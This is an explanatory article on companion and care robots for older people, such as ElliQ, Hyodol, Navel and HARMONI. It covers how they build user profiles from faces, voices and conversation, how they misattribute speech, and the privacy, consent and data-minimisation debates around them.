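# Personalised social robots for older people: privacy, consent and trust

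## Companion and care robots for older people

A socially assistive robot helps people mainly by talking, reminding, encouraging or keeping them company, rather than through physical work such as lifting or washing. Older people, usually defined as those aged 65 or over, are among its main users. Governments and care providers have taken an interest because more people are growing old alone while care workers are scarce. Ferrer and Waldersee reported in *Dancing robots bring support, company to Barcelona elderly* (2026) that nearly two million people over 65 in Spain live alone and that, by some estimates, the country must double its long-term care workforce by 2030.

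Early companion robots such as Paro, which is shaped like a baby harp seal, could not hold a conversation. Many of the robots in use in 2026 can, and they also store information from those conversations in a user profile. Engineers, care providers and ethicists disagree about how much this profile should contain, who should see it, and whether it should exist at all.

### Robots in private homes

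ElliQ, a tabletop robot from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, looks like a small lamp with a swivelling head beside a touch screen. It often speaks first, unlike a smart speaker, which waits for a command. It can light up and talk when its user enters the room, suggest stretching exercises, give medication reminders and connect calls to relatives, as Quiroz-Gutierrez described in *Forget Gen Z* (2026). Intuition Robotics markets it to people aged 60 and over who spend most of the day alone, sells it only in the United States, and says it does not suit people with severe cognitive impairment.

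Intuition Robotics lists four microphones, two cameras and a temperature sensor in ElliQ's hardware. The company tells customers that the cameras only detect motion and do not record, and that they are also used for video calls and selfies. Yet its *ElliQ Privacy Policy* (2025) lists video as part of the interaction content that the company may hold. Oitzman and Demaitre (2026) report in *Negotiating independence* that by January 2026 the device was also using its camera to assess balance and fall risk.

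Hyodol is a soft talking doll, made by a South Korean startup of the same name, that looks and acts like a small grandchild. The company says about 14,500 are in use in South Korea (The Star, *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly*, 2026). Its conversation comes partly from ChatGPT and partly from scripts that the company's head, Kim Ji-hee, based on interviews. The doll has touch and movement sensors in its head, hands, ears and body, as well as microphones and motion sensors. Every day it asks about mood, pain, meals, medication and sleep.

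*Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes 278 participants who lived with the robot in areas of South Korea with few medical services. Their average age was 80.7, about 93% lived alone, and half had no formal education, which matters when consent depends on a written form. Accounts differ on who sees users' answers. Kim says that users consent beforehand to share certain health-related recordings with their welfare workers, while Jung and colleagues say that all monitoring data go to guardians and local welfare centres through an app.

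Other designs are larger. Barcelona has placed 600 robots in homes and care centres under a programme for people in the early stages of cognitive decline. Each robot is 1.35 metres tall, has a screen, gives reminders, and carries a camera that staff can switch on remotely in an emergency. Robots that move around a home by themselves are still rare. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes a pilot in which a wheeled robot from a University of New Hampshire laboratory rolls out several times a day to prompt a 59-year-old man with dementia to exercise, eat or drink. Humanoid robots are still far from useful in most homes, and one that fell could injure a frail person.

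### Robots in care homes

Humanoids are more common in care homes, where staff can supervise them. Navel, from a Munich startup, is 72 centimetres tall, with large three-dimensional eyes, cameras and other sensors. It addresses residents by name and brings up things they said before. The International Federation of Robotics' *Social Robotics in Long-Term Care* (2026) reports on two German homes that have tested it since late 2023, under the names Emma and Oskar. Staff started and accompanied the sessions. Most sessions took place in residents' rooms, and some were with groups of up to five. The robot cannot move around the building by itself, so it often took up staff time instead of saving it.

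Abi, an Australian humanoid robot that its maker says can recognise people over time, arrived in 2026 at a home for people with dementia near Sacramento. Nursing researchers from UC Davis (2026) are observing up to 25 residents there for a year. On Abi's first day, some residents answered its questions and others only watched. Fortune (2025) reported that Robin, a robot programmed to act like a little girl, was in 30 American health facilities by September 2025, including nursing homes and children's wards.

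*How large is China's companion robot market?* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026) describes a nursing home in Shenzhen where one robot led tai chi, another played Chinese chess and a third recited a poem, all in the same activity room. UBTECH, which makes another of the home's robots, says its software distinguishes more than 20 emotions with over 90% accuracy. In shared rooms like this one, the robots' sensors pick up everyone present, not only the person a robot is talking to.

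### Who pays

Private customers in the United States pay from $40 a month for ElliQ, plus a $250 starting fee. Many users pay nothing, because ageing agencies in New York, Florida, Michigan, Wisconsin, Washington and Maryland have given the device away, according to AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*. The Star's *For older people who are lonely, is the solution a robot friend?* reports that New York had handed out roughly 900 by July 2024, at a cost of about $700,000 a year, and that the state's ageing office says 95% of users find them helpful against loneliness. Washington also pays for ElliQ through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, with no cap on the number of eligible recipients.

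In South Korea, municipalities supply many of the Hyodol dolls. Barcelona used a €3.8 million grant from the European Union's pandemic recovery funds. The German care provider that tested Navel used its own money. Worldcrunch reports that the robot costs €28,000 to buy or €970 a month to lease. The manufacturer told heise online that German care-insurance rules do not yet let homes bill for such a robot (*Soon 100 social robots from Navel Robotics in use*).

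The person who lives with the robot is often not its buyer, and buyers have their own priorities. In Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ*, Dor Skuler, the head of Intuition Robotics, said that to win over insurers the company had to shift its pitch from ElliQ's benefits for older adults to its benefits for health plans, which meant adding many features. The newer features include continuously updated estimates of how well users cope with daily life and alerts when their behaviour changes.

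### From typed-in preferences to inferred profiles

A few years ago, a robot's knowledge of its user could be a short list of facts. In *Exploring the Presence of Humanoid Social Robots at Home*, Leung, Zhao and colleagues (2022) placed Ka Ka, a 30-centimetre humanoid, in four Hong Kong homes for two weeks, with users aged between 65 and 86. The researchers asked about each person's background, favourite songs and important dates, including the times for medicines and the next medical appointment, and entered the answers through an app. Users and relatives could then update the calendar. Ka Ka played the songs and announced the medicines. The system also logged 506 interactions, but the researchers used the logs to study which features people liked, not to rewrite anyone's profile. A daughter could more or less have listed from memory what the robot held about her mother, since the family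 had supplied it.

Current robots build much of the profile themselves, by recognising faces and voices and extracting facts from speech. Skuler said in 2024 that ElliQ remembers every conversation with its user. Since then, Oitzman and Demaitre report, the company has moved from pre-programmed routines to large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and a store of personal context it calls a "memory net". When a user chats about a trip to the market, the software can now treat what she says as evidence of how independently she lives, and turn it into a score that the company says can go to Medicaid or long-term care providers. The software also tracks changes in sleep, mood and activity. These are the maker's descriptions, and their article cites no test of how accurate the scores are.

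A model for detecting depression risk has been tested with Hyodol users but is not yet part of the doll. *Detection of depression risk among older adults using home-deployed socially assistive robots* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model was trained on the records of 170 users and tested on 45 others. It relied mainly on how often people chatted with the doll, patted or tapped it, did its quizzes and ate regular meals, and on how positive their answers to its daily questions were. Compared with clinical surveys and interviews, the model correctly flagged 31 of the 33 people who were depressed or at risk, but it also flagged 9 of the 12 who were neither.

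That result shows why inference increases the risk. A system can use a pat on a doll's head as evidence about a person's mental health, and its conclusion may be wrong. Because nobody typed that conclusion in, the family is not in a good position to notice the mistake. An inferred profile also keeps growing without anyone deciding that it should, and it can include information about people who were only in the room.

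### An invented resident

Edith and her care home are invented, but each thing her robot does has a counterpart in the machines described above. She is 84 and has mild memory loss. Most afternoons she sits in a lounge with about ten others and a talking robot that recognises faces and stores conversations. She enjoys its company but often forgets that it keeps what she says. Her daughter Anna visits on Sundays. George, who sits next to Edith, has never signed up for the robot but joins in the conversations.

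Edith's **user profile** is the robot's stored record of her identity, traits, preferences, health details and past conversations. Anna typed in some of it and the software inferred the rest. All of it is **personal data**, meaning information that someone can connect to an identifiable person, directly or by combining it with other information. Her face identifies her directly, while her fondness for dance bands becomes personal data once it is stored in a file under her name.

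**Data minimisation** means collecting, using and keeping only the personal data that a stated purpose needs. To play Edith's favourite songs, the robot needs only a list of titles, not a recording of the afternoon when she named them. *Privacy in the age of robotics*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, recommends that developers work out which data the robot needs to operate. It also recommends that they remove names and other identifiers or replace them with codes whenever possible, even where the robot must tell people apart.

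**Informed consent** is voluntary agreement by someone who understands what they are agreeing to and can withdraw. It depends on **capacity**, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at the time they make it. Capacity can vary with the decision and the time of day. Edith may be able to decide whether to chat with the robot but not whether a company may store her voice for years, and she may manage the harder decision after breakfast but not in the evening. When she lacks the capacity for full consent, she can still give **assent**, an expressed willingness to take part, for instance by pulling her chair closer.

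George is a **bystander**, someone the robot sees or hears who is not its registered user. Anna, the care workers and anyone else's visitors are bystanders too.

**Trust** is Edith's willingness to rely on the robot, and **trustworthiness** is whether the robot and its maker deserve it. Either can exist without the other. For *Emma the Social Robot*, Hornickel (2026) photographed a real care-home resident, Waltraud, who was sceptical of the Navel robot at first but came to feel a bond with it. Her change in attitude is evidence of trust, but it doesn't show where her conversations are stored or who can read them.

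### Three views of the profile

Supporters of detailed profiles argue that useful care depends on them, because a robot that knows nothing about its user can only offer what it offers everybody. Advocates of minimisation argue that robots should collect and keep as little data as possible, since nobody can leak or misuse a record that does not exist. A more sceptical group argues that even careful data handling does not resolve the main ethical objections, such as the worry that families will visit less once a machine seems to be looking after their parents.

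They disagree on four questions: whether profiles help older people, whether someone in Edith's position can give meaningful consent, whether the data are safe, and what the law requires of the companies and care homes that hold them.

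## How a robot builds a profile from faces, voices and conversation

HARMONI is a research system that lets one robot talk with several people and remember each of them separately. Researchers in Paris designed it with nursing homes in mind and connected it to Mirokai, a social robot from Enchanted Tools. *HARMONI* (Malécot, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) describes the software component by component, so readers can follow a spoken sentence from the microphone to the stored record.

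Edith, the invented resident, is sitting beside George in the lounge when she says to the robot, "Is it Thursday I see the doctor? These new tablets make me dizzy." The robot should answer her question and remember the dizziness.

### One sentence, step by step

One program detects speech in the audio, while a face detector finds every face in the camera image, including those of Edith, George and a passing care worker. To find the speaker, HARMONI places 68 reference points on each face and compares the lip movements with the sound. Edith's lips move during the speech while George's stay still, which suggests that she is speaking. The comparison is harder if George is chewing.

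HARMONI then turns the audio into text with a version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. The later steps rely on this transcript, so a misheard word can become a stored fact, and Whisper mishears some older people more than others. In *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026) tested two of the smaller Whisper models on recordings of 83 older adults reading commands to Amazon's Alexa. The models got significantly more words wrong for the 25 people with dementia than for those with normal cognition, but did no worse for the 28 people with mild cognitive impairment, the group closest to Edith.

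*The PARLO Dementia Corpus* (2026) tested a larger Whisper model on German recordings. The model made more errors with people who had mild impairment than with healthy speakers, and the most with people who had dementia. It made the fewest errors when people read a story aloud or described a picture, because their speech was then structured and continuous. Talk in a lounge is full of pauses and half-finished sentences, so Cohn and colleagues' result for read-out commands may be too optimistic for Edith.

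Next, the system has to decide whose profile to open. From Edith's picture it computes a **face embedding**, a list of numbers arranged so that two pictures of the same face give similar lists. It compares her list with the lists in its database. A common way to compare two lists $a$ and $b$ is to treat them as arrows and take the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

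Two arrows that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. If the best match is good enough, the system opens that person's profile; otherwise it creates a new one. The robot can recognise Edith next week only if it keeps her embedding from this week, so face recognition always leaves a biometric record, a measurement of her body that can identify her.

Another component estimates Edith's age, gender and emotion from her picture, the sound of her voice and the transcript. The robot uses these estimates to fill in a new profile or update an existing one.

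HARMONI converts Edith's question into an embedding too, this time one that represents meaning, and selects only the stored memories closest to it to use in its answer. It should retrieve an entry about a doctor's appointment but not her fondness for dance bands. It also looks for relevant memories of everyone else the camera can see, which is meant to help it cope with interruptions. In the designers' test scenario, the robot is reminding one resident of an appointment when another breaks in to ask where "the appointment" is, and it has to work out that the newcomer means her own. In the lounge, this means the software may search George's profile while Edith is talking.

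Finally, the system calls a large language model twice, in parallel. One call writes the reply, using the question, the selected memories and the recent conversation, and applies a filter for sensitive information. The other rewrites Edith's profile. HARMONI was also tested with a single call doing both jobs. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the profiles in the simplest set-up, another language model rated those from the separate call 8.4 out of 10 and those from the combined call 6.8.

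Because the two calls run side by side, a good reply doesn't show that the robot has updated its record correctly. The robot could tell Edith correctly that she sees the doctor on Thursday while the updating call misses the dizziness. Malécot and colleagues tested the updating step on LoCoMo, a collection of long written conversations with the facts marked in them. Gemma3-27B, HARMONI's usual model, which can run on a local computer, extracted nothing from 24% of the turns that contained a fact. GPT-4o, which runs on a company's servers, missed 2%. Llama 3, which is also openly available and much larger than Gemma, missed 91%.

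Even when the updating call picks up a fact, it may lose an important detail. When older people tried HARMONI, it could not retain exact appointment times and often replaced them with words like "soon", which would be almost useless to Edith.

### What the update rule carries forward

Malécot and colleagues write the updating step as a rule:

$$p_{u,t+1} \sim \pi_\phi(\,\cdot \mid p_{u,t},\, q_t)$$

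Here $u$ is the person whom the system has identified as the speaker, and $t$ counts the turns of the conversation. The profile before this turn is $p_{u,t}$, and the query $q_t$ is what the person has just said. The update policy $\pi_\phi$ is in practice the language model together with its instructions, and $\phi$ is the model's internal settings. The model takes the old profile and the new sentence and produces a new profile. The vertical bar means "given", and $\sim$ means "drawn from", which indicates that the result involves some chance, so the same sentence may produce different entries.

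The old profile is part of the input, so a mistake from Monday can carry over into Tuesday's version. The model may correct it if Edith says something that contradicts it, but the rule has no term for an entry's age or for whether anybody has confirmed it. The rule also treats $u$ as given, so if the face match picked the wrong person, it updates the wrong person's profile.

*Reimagining Social Robots as Recommender Systems* (Huang, Doğan and Gunes, 2026) describes a more general version of the same pattern, in which anything the robot observes can change the profile, including the user's reaction to what the robot did. *AFA* (Al-Ratrout, Ravva and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice assistant for shared homes that updates each user's profile after every turn. The assistant looks for new information in six categories, including the user's values, decision-making style and emotional triggers.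 It adds anything new to the profile and replaces any entry that the new information contradicts. This is sensible when Edith changes her mind about dance bands, but it also allows one wrong sentence to erase a correct entry.

### Meeting someone for the first time

On Edith's first afternoon with the robot, its database holds no face that matches hers, and her new profile is empty. Engineers call this lack of information about a new person the **cold start**.

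One remedy is to ask for the information, as the researchers in Hong Kong did before they set up Ka Ka. Huang and colleagues mention interviews. These take staff time, though, and someone with memory loss may tire of the questions. Huang and colleagues also describe starting with what suits people with similar characteristics and adjusting as feedback comes in.

*Reasoning LLMs for User-Aware Multimodal Conversational Agents* (Rahimi, Cattoni and colleagues, 2025) describes USER-LLM R1, an earlier system from some of the same Paris researchers that starts from the user's face. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, receives a picture of the new user along with the question. It writes a short description with an estimated age, gender, emotion and ethnicity, which for Edith might be a white woman in her seventies who seems worried. A reasoning model,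 which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, then replies to her and revises the description as the conversation goes on. If Edith mentions her eighty-fourth birthday, the model can correct her age. The robot should treat the first description as provisional, for example by checking an assumption before acting on it.

*USER-VLM 360°* (Rahimi, Bahaj and colleagues, 2025) tested the vision-language model's first guesses on 200 examples for each trait. The larger version of the model had F1 scores of 0.92 for gender, 0.74 for ethnicity, 0.52 for age and 0.35 for emotion. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model gives wrong labels or misses right ones. Emotion, which had the lowest score, is the only one of the four that changes from hour to hour and that a care home doesn't already have on file.

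The group had found similar limits before. *Demographic User Modeling for Social Robotics with Multimodal Pre-trained Models* (Rahimi, Abrini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether two other models could match photographs of real people to one-line descriptions of their age, gender and ethnicity. After extra training on photographs paired with descriptions, the better model was right 52% of the time.

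Through conversation, the robot can correct a wrong guess about Edith's age more easily than one about her emotions, because she is likely to mention her age at some point but unlikely to mention that she wasn't worried on a particular day. Guesses from faces can also reflect stereotypes, as the USER-LLM R1 paper acknowledges.

USER-LLM R1's designers tested the whole system on a benchmark of 144 triplets, each with an image, a question and a reference answer written by GPT-4o. The questions are ones older people ask about technology. The images come from FairFace, a research collection of face photographs labelled by age, gender and ethnicity, so the faces do not belong to the people who asked the questions. USER-LLM R1 scored 0.45 on the ROUGE-1 F1 measure, and the best of the four general-purpose models tested alongside it scored 0.22.

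ROUGE-1 measures word overlap. Precision is the share of words in the system's answer that also occur in the reference answer, recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the system's answer, and F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the reference is "Forward the email to your provider" and the system answers "Forward it to your provider". Four of the answer's five words appear in the six-word reference, which gives an F1 of 0.73. The answer "Never forward it to your provider" gives the opposite advice and still scores 0.67.

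The measure also penalises long answers. The general-purpose model that scored 0.22 included 61% of the reference words, compared with 52% for USER-LLM R1. But its precision was 14%, compared with 43% for USER-LLM R1, because it produced so many other words. Some of USER-LLM R1's lead may therefore come from shorter answers rather than a better understanding of the user.

The paper doesn't compare the whole system with the vision-language model that supplies its first guess, which would be a fairer comparison. That model had already scored 0.42 on the same benchmark without any reasoning model. The whole system scored about 0.03 higher, while versions with the smallest reasoning model scored 0.31.

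The benchmark may also be unable to detect much personalisation. In one example from Rahimi and colleagues, the user appears to be an Indian man in his sixties who wants to report a fraudulent email. The reference answer tells him to forward it to his email provider's abuse department or use the spam-reporting button, which is advice that could be given to anyone of any age.

Another weakness is that no older people took part in the human evaluation. Three experts, two of them specialists in technology for older people, rated answers from USER-LLM R1 and GPT-4o on a five-point scale from "not relevant" to "personalized", without knowing which system had written each answer. Across 864 scores, USER-LLM R1 did about as well as GPT-4o. That is a respectable result, since GPT-4o was given each user's profile while USER-LLM R1 had to work it out from the picture. The evaluation did not measure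 engagement or trust, although the paper says that tailored responses increase both among elderly users.

### When a sentence reaches the wrong profile

HARMONI's designers tested its recognition steps on 45 videos. Each video showed one to four people, drawn in different combinations from the same group of six, and each person asked one question. The system identified the right speaker 89.6% of the time and retrieved the right profile 97.9% of the time. Each step took a few thousandths of a second.

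For Edith's dizziness to end up in her own profile, both steps have to work. If errors in one are independent of errors in the other, the chance of that is

$$0.896 \times 0.979 \approx 0.877$$

So about 12 of every 100 sentences don't reach the right profile. If Edith says twenty sentences to the robot in an afternoon, two or three of them are not added to her profile.

The caption of the table with these results gives 80% for profile retrieval. At that rate, about 28 of every 100 sentences would be handled incorrectly. The table itself, the discussion of it and the paper's conclusion all give roughly 98%, so the caption is probably wrong, but Malécot and colleagues do not explain the difference.

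Whether the two kinds of error are independent hardly matters for a single sentence. The system would get 10.4 sentences in 100 wrong if every retrieval error fell on a sentence whose speaker it had already misidentified, and 12.5 if the two kinds of error never coincided. The test conditions matter more. Edith's lounge holds about eleven residents, along with care workers and visitors, and people there talk over one another and turn away from the camera. The test was much easier, with six people who each asked one question. It also used only 45 videos, so a single failure changes the result by about two percentage points.

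Attributing a remark to the wrong person can harm both people. Suppose Edith says that her tablets make her dizzy, and the system mistakes George for the speaker. His profile now contains a side effect from tablets he may not take, and the robot might ask him in front of everyone whether he is still dizzy. A care worker who reads his profile could pass the mistake on to his doctor. Edith's dizziness is missing from her own profile, so the robot may suggest that she stand up for some exercises. Malécot and colleagues report no such incident, and HARMONI displays the updated profile on a screen, where someone could spot the error if they were looking at George's profile and knew that the complaint was Edith's.

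The system can also create a second profile for Edith if it fails to recognise her. Her dizziness is then recorded in one profile and her medicines in the other. If Anna later asks the care home to delete the robot's data about her mother, staff may find only one of the profiles.

Some systems recognise people by voice, which helps when a face is turned away. But voices vary with health, background noise and time. *From Voiceprints to User Entities* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied repeated recordings of 373 speakers, 118 of whom could be followed for about a year. The researchers stored each person's first recording as a voiceprint, the vocal equivalent of a face embedding, and set the system to accept no more than about 2% of other people's voices. At that setting, it failed to recognise the speaker in 30% of recordings made within a day of the first and 56% of those made about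 a year later. A newer voice model did much better, but its failure rate also rose, from 5% to 13%.

A robot can keep up with a changing voice by averaging each new recording into the stored voiceprint. But if it mistakes George for Edith, it averages his voice into her voiceprint, which will then match him slightly better the next time he speaks. Each mistake therefore makes another between the same two people more likely, so errors over several weeks are not independent, contrary to the assumption in the calculation above.

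Zhang and colleagues tested a safeguard that uses two thresholds. A fairly good voice match is enough for the system to file a sentence under someone's name, but only a very good match can change that person's stored voiceprint. They ran 4,113 personal questions in synthetic voices through the system. When every accepted recording changed the voiceprint, 115 questions retrieved another person's memories, compared with none under the stricter rule. The safeguard does not repair the profile, however, because the system never automatically corrects a fact filed under the wrong name.

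Even when a robot recognises the speaker correctly and its language model receives the right profile, the model can still write a reply that would suit somebody else. Al-Ratrout and colleagues describe a grandmother who asks a shared assistant about her medication and gets a reply shaped by her grandson's questions about games, a problem they call persona confusion. When their assistant kept a separate memory for each voice, the share of replies that it matched to the right person rose from 36% to 61% in simulated conversations. Voice recognition errors seem unlikely to explain all the remaining failures, since there were none in a separate test with 50 clips of five synthetic voices.

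### Observed, stated and inferred data

By the time the robot has answered Edith, it has handled three kinds of data about her. **Observed data** are the sensors' recordings and the measurements the software takes directly from them, such as a face embedding. **Stated data** are what Edith says about herself. **Inferred data** are conclusions the software draws, such as her age from her face or her mood from her voice.

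| What HARMONI handles | Kind of data | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Short audio and video recordings | Observed | The version for the Mirokai robot saves them |
| Edith's face embedding | Observed | Stays in the database for later recognition |
| Who else is in view | Observed | Part of the short-term record of the session |
| "These new tablets make me dizzy" | Stated | Stays in her conversation history, and in her profile if the updating call catches it |
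| Estimated age and gender | Inferred | Go into the profile; later estimates can change them |
| Estimated emotion | Inferred | Goes into the profile; later estimates can change it |

Malécot and colleagues acknowledge that saved recordings raise privacy concerns and plan to replace the recordings with live streaming. Deleting them would still leave the embedding, the conversation history and the profile, which the robot needs to remember anyone.

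The same fact can be stated in one system and inferred in another. Huang and colleagues list age and gender among the things that users tell a robot, while HARMONI estimates both from pictures and sound. Nobody reading "aged about 75" in a profile can tell whether it was stated or inferred unless the software also records where the entry came from. The updating call can also mix inferences into what a user said. Edith said that her tablets make her dizzy. If the model writes that she has a side effect from blood pressure medicine, it has added a diagnosis and a type of drug that she never mentioned, and a care worker who reads the entry may think Edith said this herself.

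The robot head Kim, built in Stuttgart, goes further and attaches an emotion to each memory. Aschenbrenner, Heisler and colleagues (2026), in *Not Forgotten*, have a language model rate how pleasant or unpleasant the user's state seems, $v$, and how calm or agitated, $a$, each on a scale from −1 to 1. The ratings help to determine how strong a memory is:

$$S = \left(3F_{\text{time}} + 2\ln(1+N) + 1.5F_{\text{recency}}\right)\left(1 + 0.5\sqrt{v^2+a^2}\right)$$

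$F_{\text{time}}$ falls from 1 to 0 over the ten days after Kim stores the memory. $F_{\text{recency}}$ falls from 1 to 0 over the twenty days after Kim last used it, and $N$ counts how often Kim has used it. The memory of a remark made in great distress can be up to 1.7 times as strong as if the remark had been made calmly. If Edith told Kim about her dizziness and the subject never came up again, the memory's strength would drop to zero within three weeks. If Kim recalled it even once, some strength would remain permanently, because $N$ never goes down.

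Even a memory with no strength left may still be recalled, because Kim chooses memories mainly by how closely they match the current topic. Strength mostly decides between memories that match about equally well. A question about tablets months later could still bring up the memory of the dizziness. Al-Ratrout and colleagues' assistant keeps a user's last ten conversations in a temporary store, has GPT-4o summarise them, and then deletes them. The summary is kept permanently, including any mistakes, and can no longer be checked against the original conversations.

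George has a profile as well, because HARMONI treats anyone who speaks to the robot as a user. The first time he joined in, the software would have found no match for his face and created an entry with an embedding and his estimated age, gender and emotion.

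## The case for detailed profiles

Supporters of detailed profiles want a robot to know its user the way a regular care worker does. A care worker who has known Edith for a year knows about the dance bands and the Sunday visits, and would notice if Edith seemed less steady than last month. A robotics researcher interviewed for *Balancing personalization and privacy* (Mannheim, Edan and colleagues, 2026) compared a robot's profile of its user with what people remember about each other. He said that we treat different people differently, and that a robot can do the same only if it identifies the person in front of it and keeps what it has learned.

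### What a robot loses when it forgets

A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless other software stores it and feeds it back in. Aschenbrenner and colleagues, who built the memory for the robot head Kim, consider this forgetting an inconvenience in a chatbot but a breach of an "implicit social contract" in a robot with a face, because people who confide in a robot expect it to remember.

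Older people also seem to expect a companion device to get to know them over time. Rahman, Nasri and colleagues (2026), in *MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind*, showed storyboards of a talking memory companion to 11 Americans aged 63 to 78. One participant assumed that after long use the device would have "some history with me" and would not need to start from the beginning.

Reminders provide a more practical argument. Hofstede, Ipakchian Askari and colleagues (2025), in *A field study to explore user experiences with socially assistive robots*, put a small talking robot in the homes of older people in Italy, Switzerland and the Netherlands for two to six weeks. Most participants found the medication reminders useful. But one woman had to take her medicine at a time that depended on when she finished dinner, and the robot spoke at fixed times set by her carers. To remind her at the right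 time, it would have had to watch or listen at dinner to know when she had stopped eating.

In the Netherlands, the researchers also wrote personal details into the robot's messages, such as news about a favourite sports team. Many Dutch participants later quoted these messages appreciatively, while the Italian and Swiss participants did not recall theirs. The comparison is loose, because the Italian trials lasted longer and the Dutch participants tried two different robots. The finding also supports something more modest than a detailed profile, since a family member could type in a favourite team.

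A robot that knows its user's routine can speak more often without being asked. According to *A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services* (2026), locally stored profiles let a system start reminders and conversations at suitable moments. But if users cannot control when, how often and on what subjects it speaks, its help becomes a constant disturbance.

Supporters also hope that robots will detect changes in health, which requires a record of the person's earlier health. The Hyodol depression model is an early attempt at something like this. Jung and colleagues tested it on everyone with symptoms, and also tested whether it could pick out the people whom a psychiatrist had diagnosed with depression that needed a referral. It flagged 9 of these 10 people, but also 28 of the other 35. This means 24% of its flags were correct, compared with the 22% expected from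 picking people at random.

The model also compared users with one another, using averages over about four weeks or more. It did not look for changes in any one person, which Jung and colleagues leave to later work. They suggest that a flag should lead first to a step such as a phone call from a welfare worker, rather than directly to a referral. They also expect that adding what users say and how their voices sound would reduce the false alarms. That may be right, but supporters of a profile that performs badly can always say that it needed more data.

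All of these functions require the robot to know who is speaking. The director of a robotics company told Mannheim and colleagues: "A robot that does not run facial recognition cannot be a social robot." He said that developers who claim to manage without facial recognition are either lying or not making social robots.

The robot in Edith's lounge needs to tell residents apart, but it doesn't have to use their faces. *A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services* cites a system called e-VITA, which separates the voices of household members on the device itself, though a voiceprint is still biometric data. A robot that lives with one person could assume that she is the one talking, but it would then record her visitors' remarks as hers.

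### What developers collect

Mannheim and colleagues interviewed the director and 17 others who research or develop socially assistive robots for older people. About half of the 18 work at universities and research institutes, and half at companies. Their average age was 41, and fifteen had a technical background. The interviews covered what data the robots need, how older people had reacted to its collection, and whether they had any say in it.

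From the answers, Mannheim and colleagues compiled a list of 41 types of data in nine categories:

| Category | Types of data | Mentions | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement and interaction | 9 | 21 | Usage data, time of use, reminders |
| Acceptance | 5 | 20 | Trust, satisfaction, willingness to use the robot |
| Faces and images | 3 | 20 | Video, facial expression or recognition, eye contact |
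| Position and movement | 6 | 17 | Distance from the robot, gait, mapping |
| Social network and emotions | 4 | 14 | Contacts, time with family, emotions |
| Research | 3 | 13 | Interviews, observations, questionnaires |
| Health | 6 | 12 | Sleep, eating, hand grip |
| Language and sound | 3 | 8 | Choice of words, voice |
| Activities and games | 2 | 6 | Level reached in a cognitive game |

A single robot does not necessarily collect all of this, and the list includes questionnaires and other material that developers gather only while testing a robot. But one type of data can cover many measurements. "Family time", for instance, could include the day, the duration, who came and what they did together. Mannheim and colleagues estimate that the total number of variables may be in the hundreds.

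A product manager named the most types of data of any interviewee. His robot saved everything its users said and when they said it, as well as their weight, how they had slept, what they had eaten and their children's phone numbers. Another interviewee, a researcher, described trying to capture data during weekend visits to nursing homes, when residents showed the robot to their families, so someone like Anna could end up in the dataset just by visiting her mother.

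A chief executive named no types of data, even when the interviewer asked him directly. He talked instead about consent and the privacy laws his robots comply with. Mannheim and colleagues found that their interviewees mainly treated privacy as a matter of compliance, and that older people had no part in designing how the robots handle data.

### All or nothing

Interviewees often said that users need more control and transparency. In practice, users usually had to accept everything the robot collected or do without it. A researcher who also worked as a product manager recalled that some people had refused to share certain information, which she said meant they were not good candidates for the product. Their refusals did not affect the design because, in her view, people care about what a product does for them, not the data it collects.

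The product manager whose robot saved everything said it had no switches for turning off individual functions. He reasoned that if you bring a robot with cameras into your house, "you probably care less about privacy". Yet when he had the robot at home, he had a plastic camera cover that his company had made for internal use.

Mannheim and colleagues object that this assumption may rest on a stereotype, which they link to ageism. Developers see older people as lonely or in need of help, and therefore as ideal users, but also assume that they are indifferent to privacy. Earlier research they cite found that concerns about trust and control over privacy are among the main reasons older people do not accept robots.

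The product manager's reasoning has another weakness. If everyone who objects to the data collection has to turn the robot down, the remaining users will seem unconcerned, whatever older people in general think.

The field study in three countries partly supports the developers. Hofstede and colleagues found that many older participants worried little or not at all about privacy. Some said they had "nothing to hide", and many trusted the carers who had helped set up the robot. The carers were more worried, particularly about the camera and microphone. But these older people had already agreed to a trial, and one of them accepted the robot because "our data is everywhere", which sounds more like resignation than indifference. Older participants also valued a sleep mode that let them mute the system.

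More control might even persuade people to share more data. One of Mannheim and colleagues' interviewees described a group of older people who at first wanted no data to leave the robot. After discussing the advantages, such as keeping their doctor informed, they agreed to share data as long as they could decide which data went to whom. It is less clear whether someone with memory loss could make such choices item by item.

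### Four possible robots

Developers have reasons both to store personal data and to avoid storing it, sometimes within the same company. The director who insisted on face recognition also said that his company tries hard not to store private data on its robots, because it would then have to manage that data. The robots process faces and speech without an internet connection, and a buyer who connects one takes responsibility for the data. But the robots would still have to keep a user's face embedding to recognise her later.

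Mannheim and colleagues call this the "personalization-data-storing paradox". Deleting data after each session protects privacy and makes it easier to comply with the law, but it also removes what the robot needs for personalisation. They sort robots by two decisions, whether to store personal data and whether to connect to the internet, which gives four types:

| | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
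| **Stores no personal data** | Cannot recognise the user or personalise beyond a single session; easiest to square with privacy rules | Offers more varied interaction, but still only within a single session; the privacy risk depends on what it sends |
| **Stores personal data** | Can personalise in a controlled setting; privacy depends on who has access to the robot and what the user agreed to | Can recognise the user and keep adapting to her in different settings; raises the most serious privacy, legal and ethical concerns |

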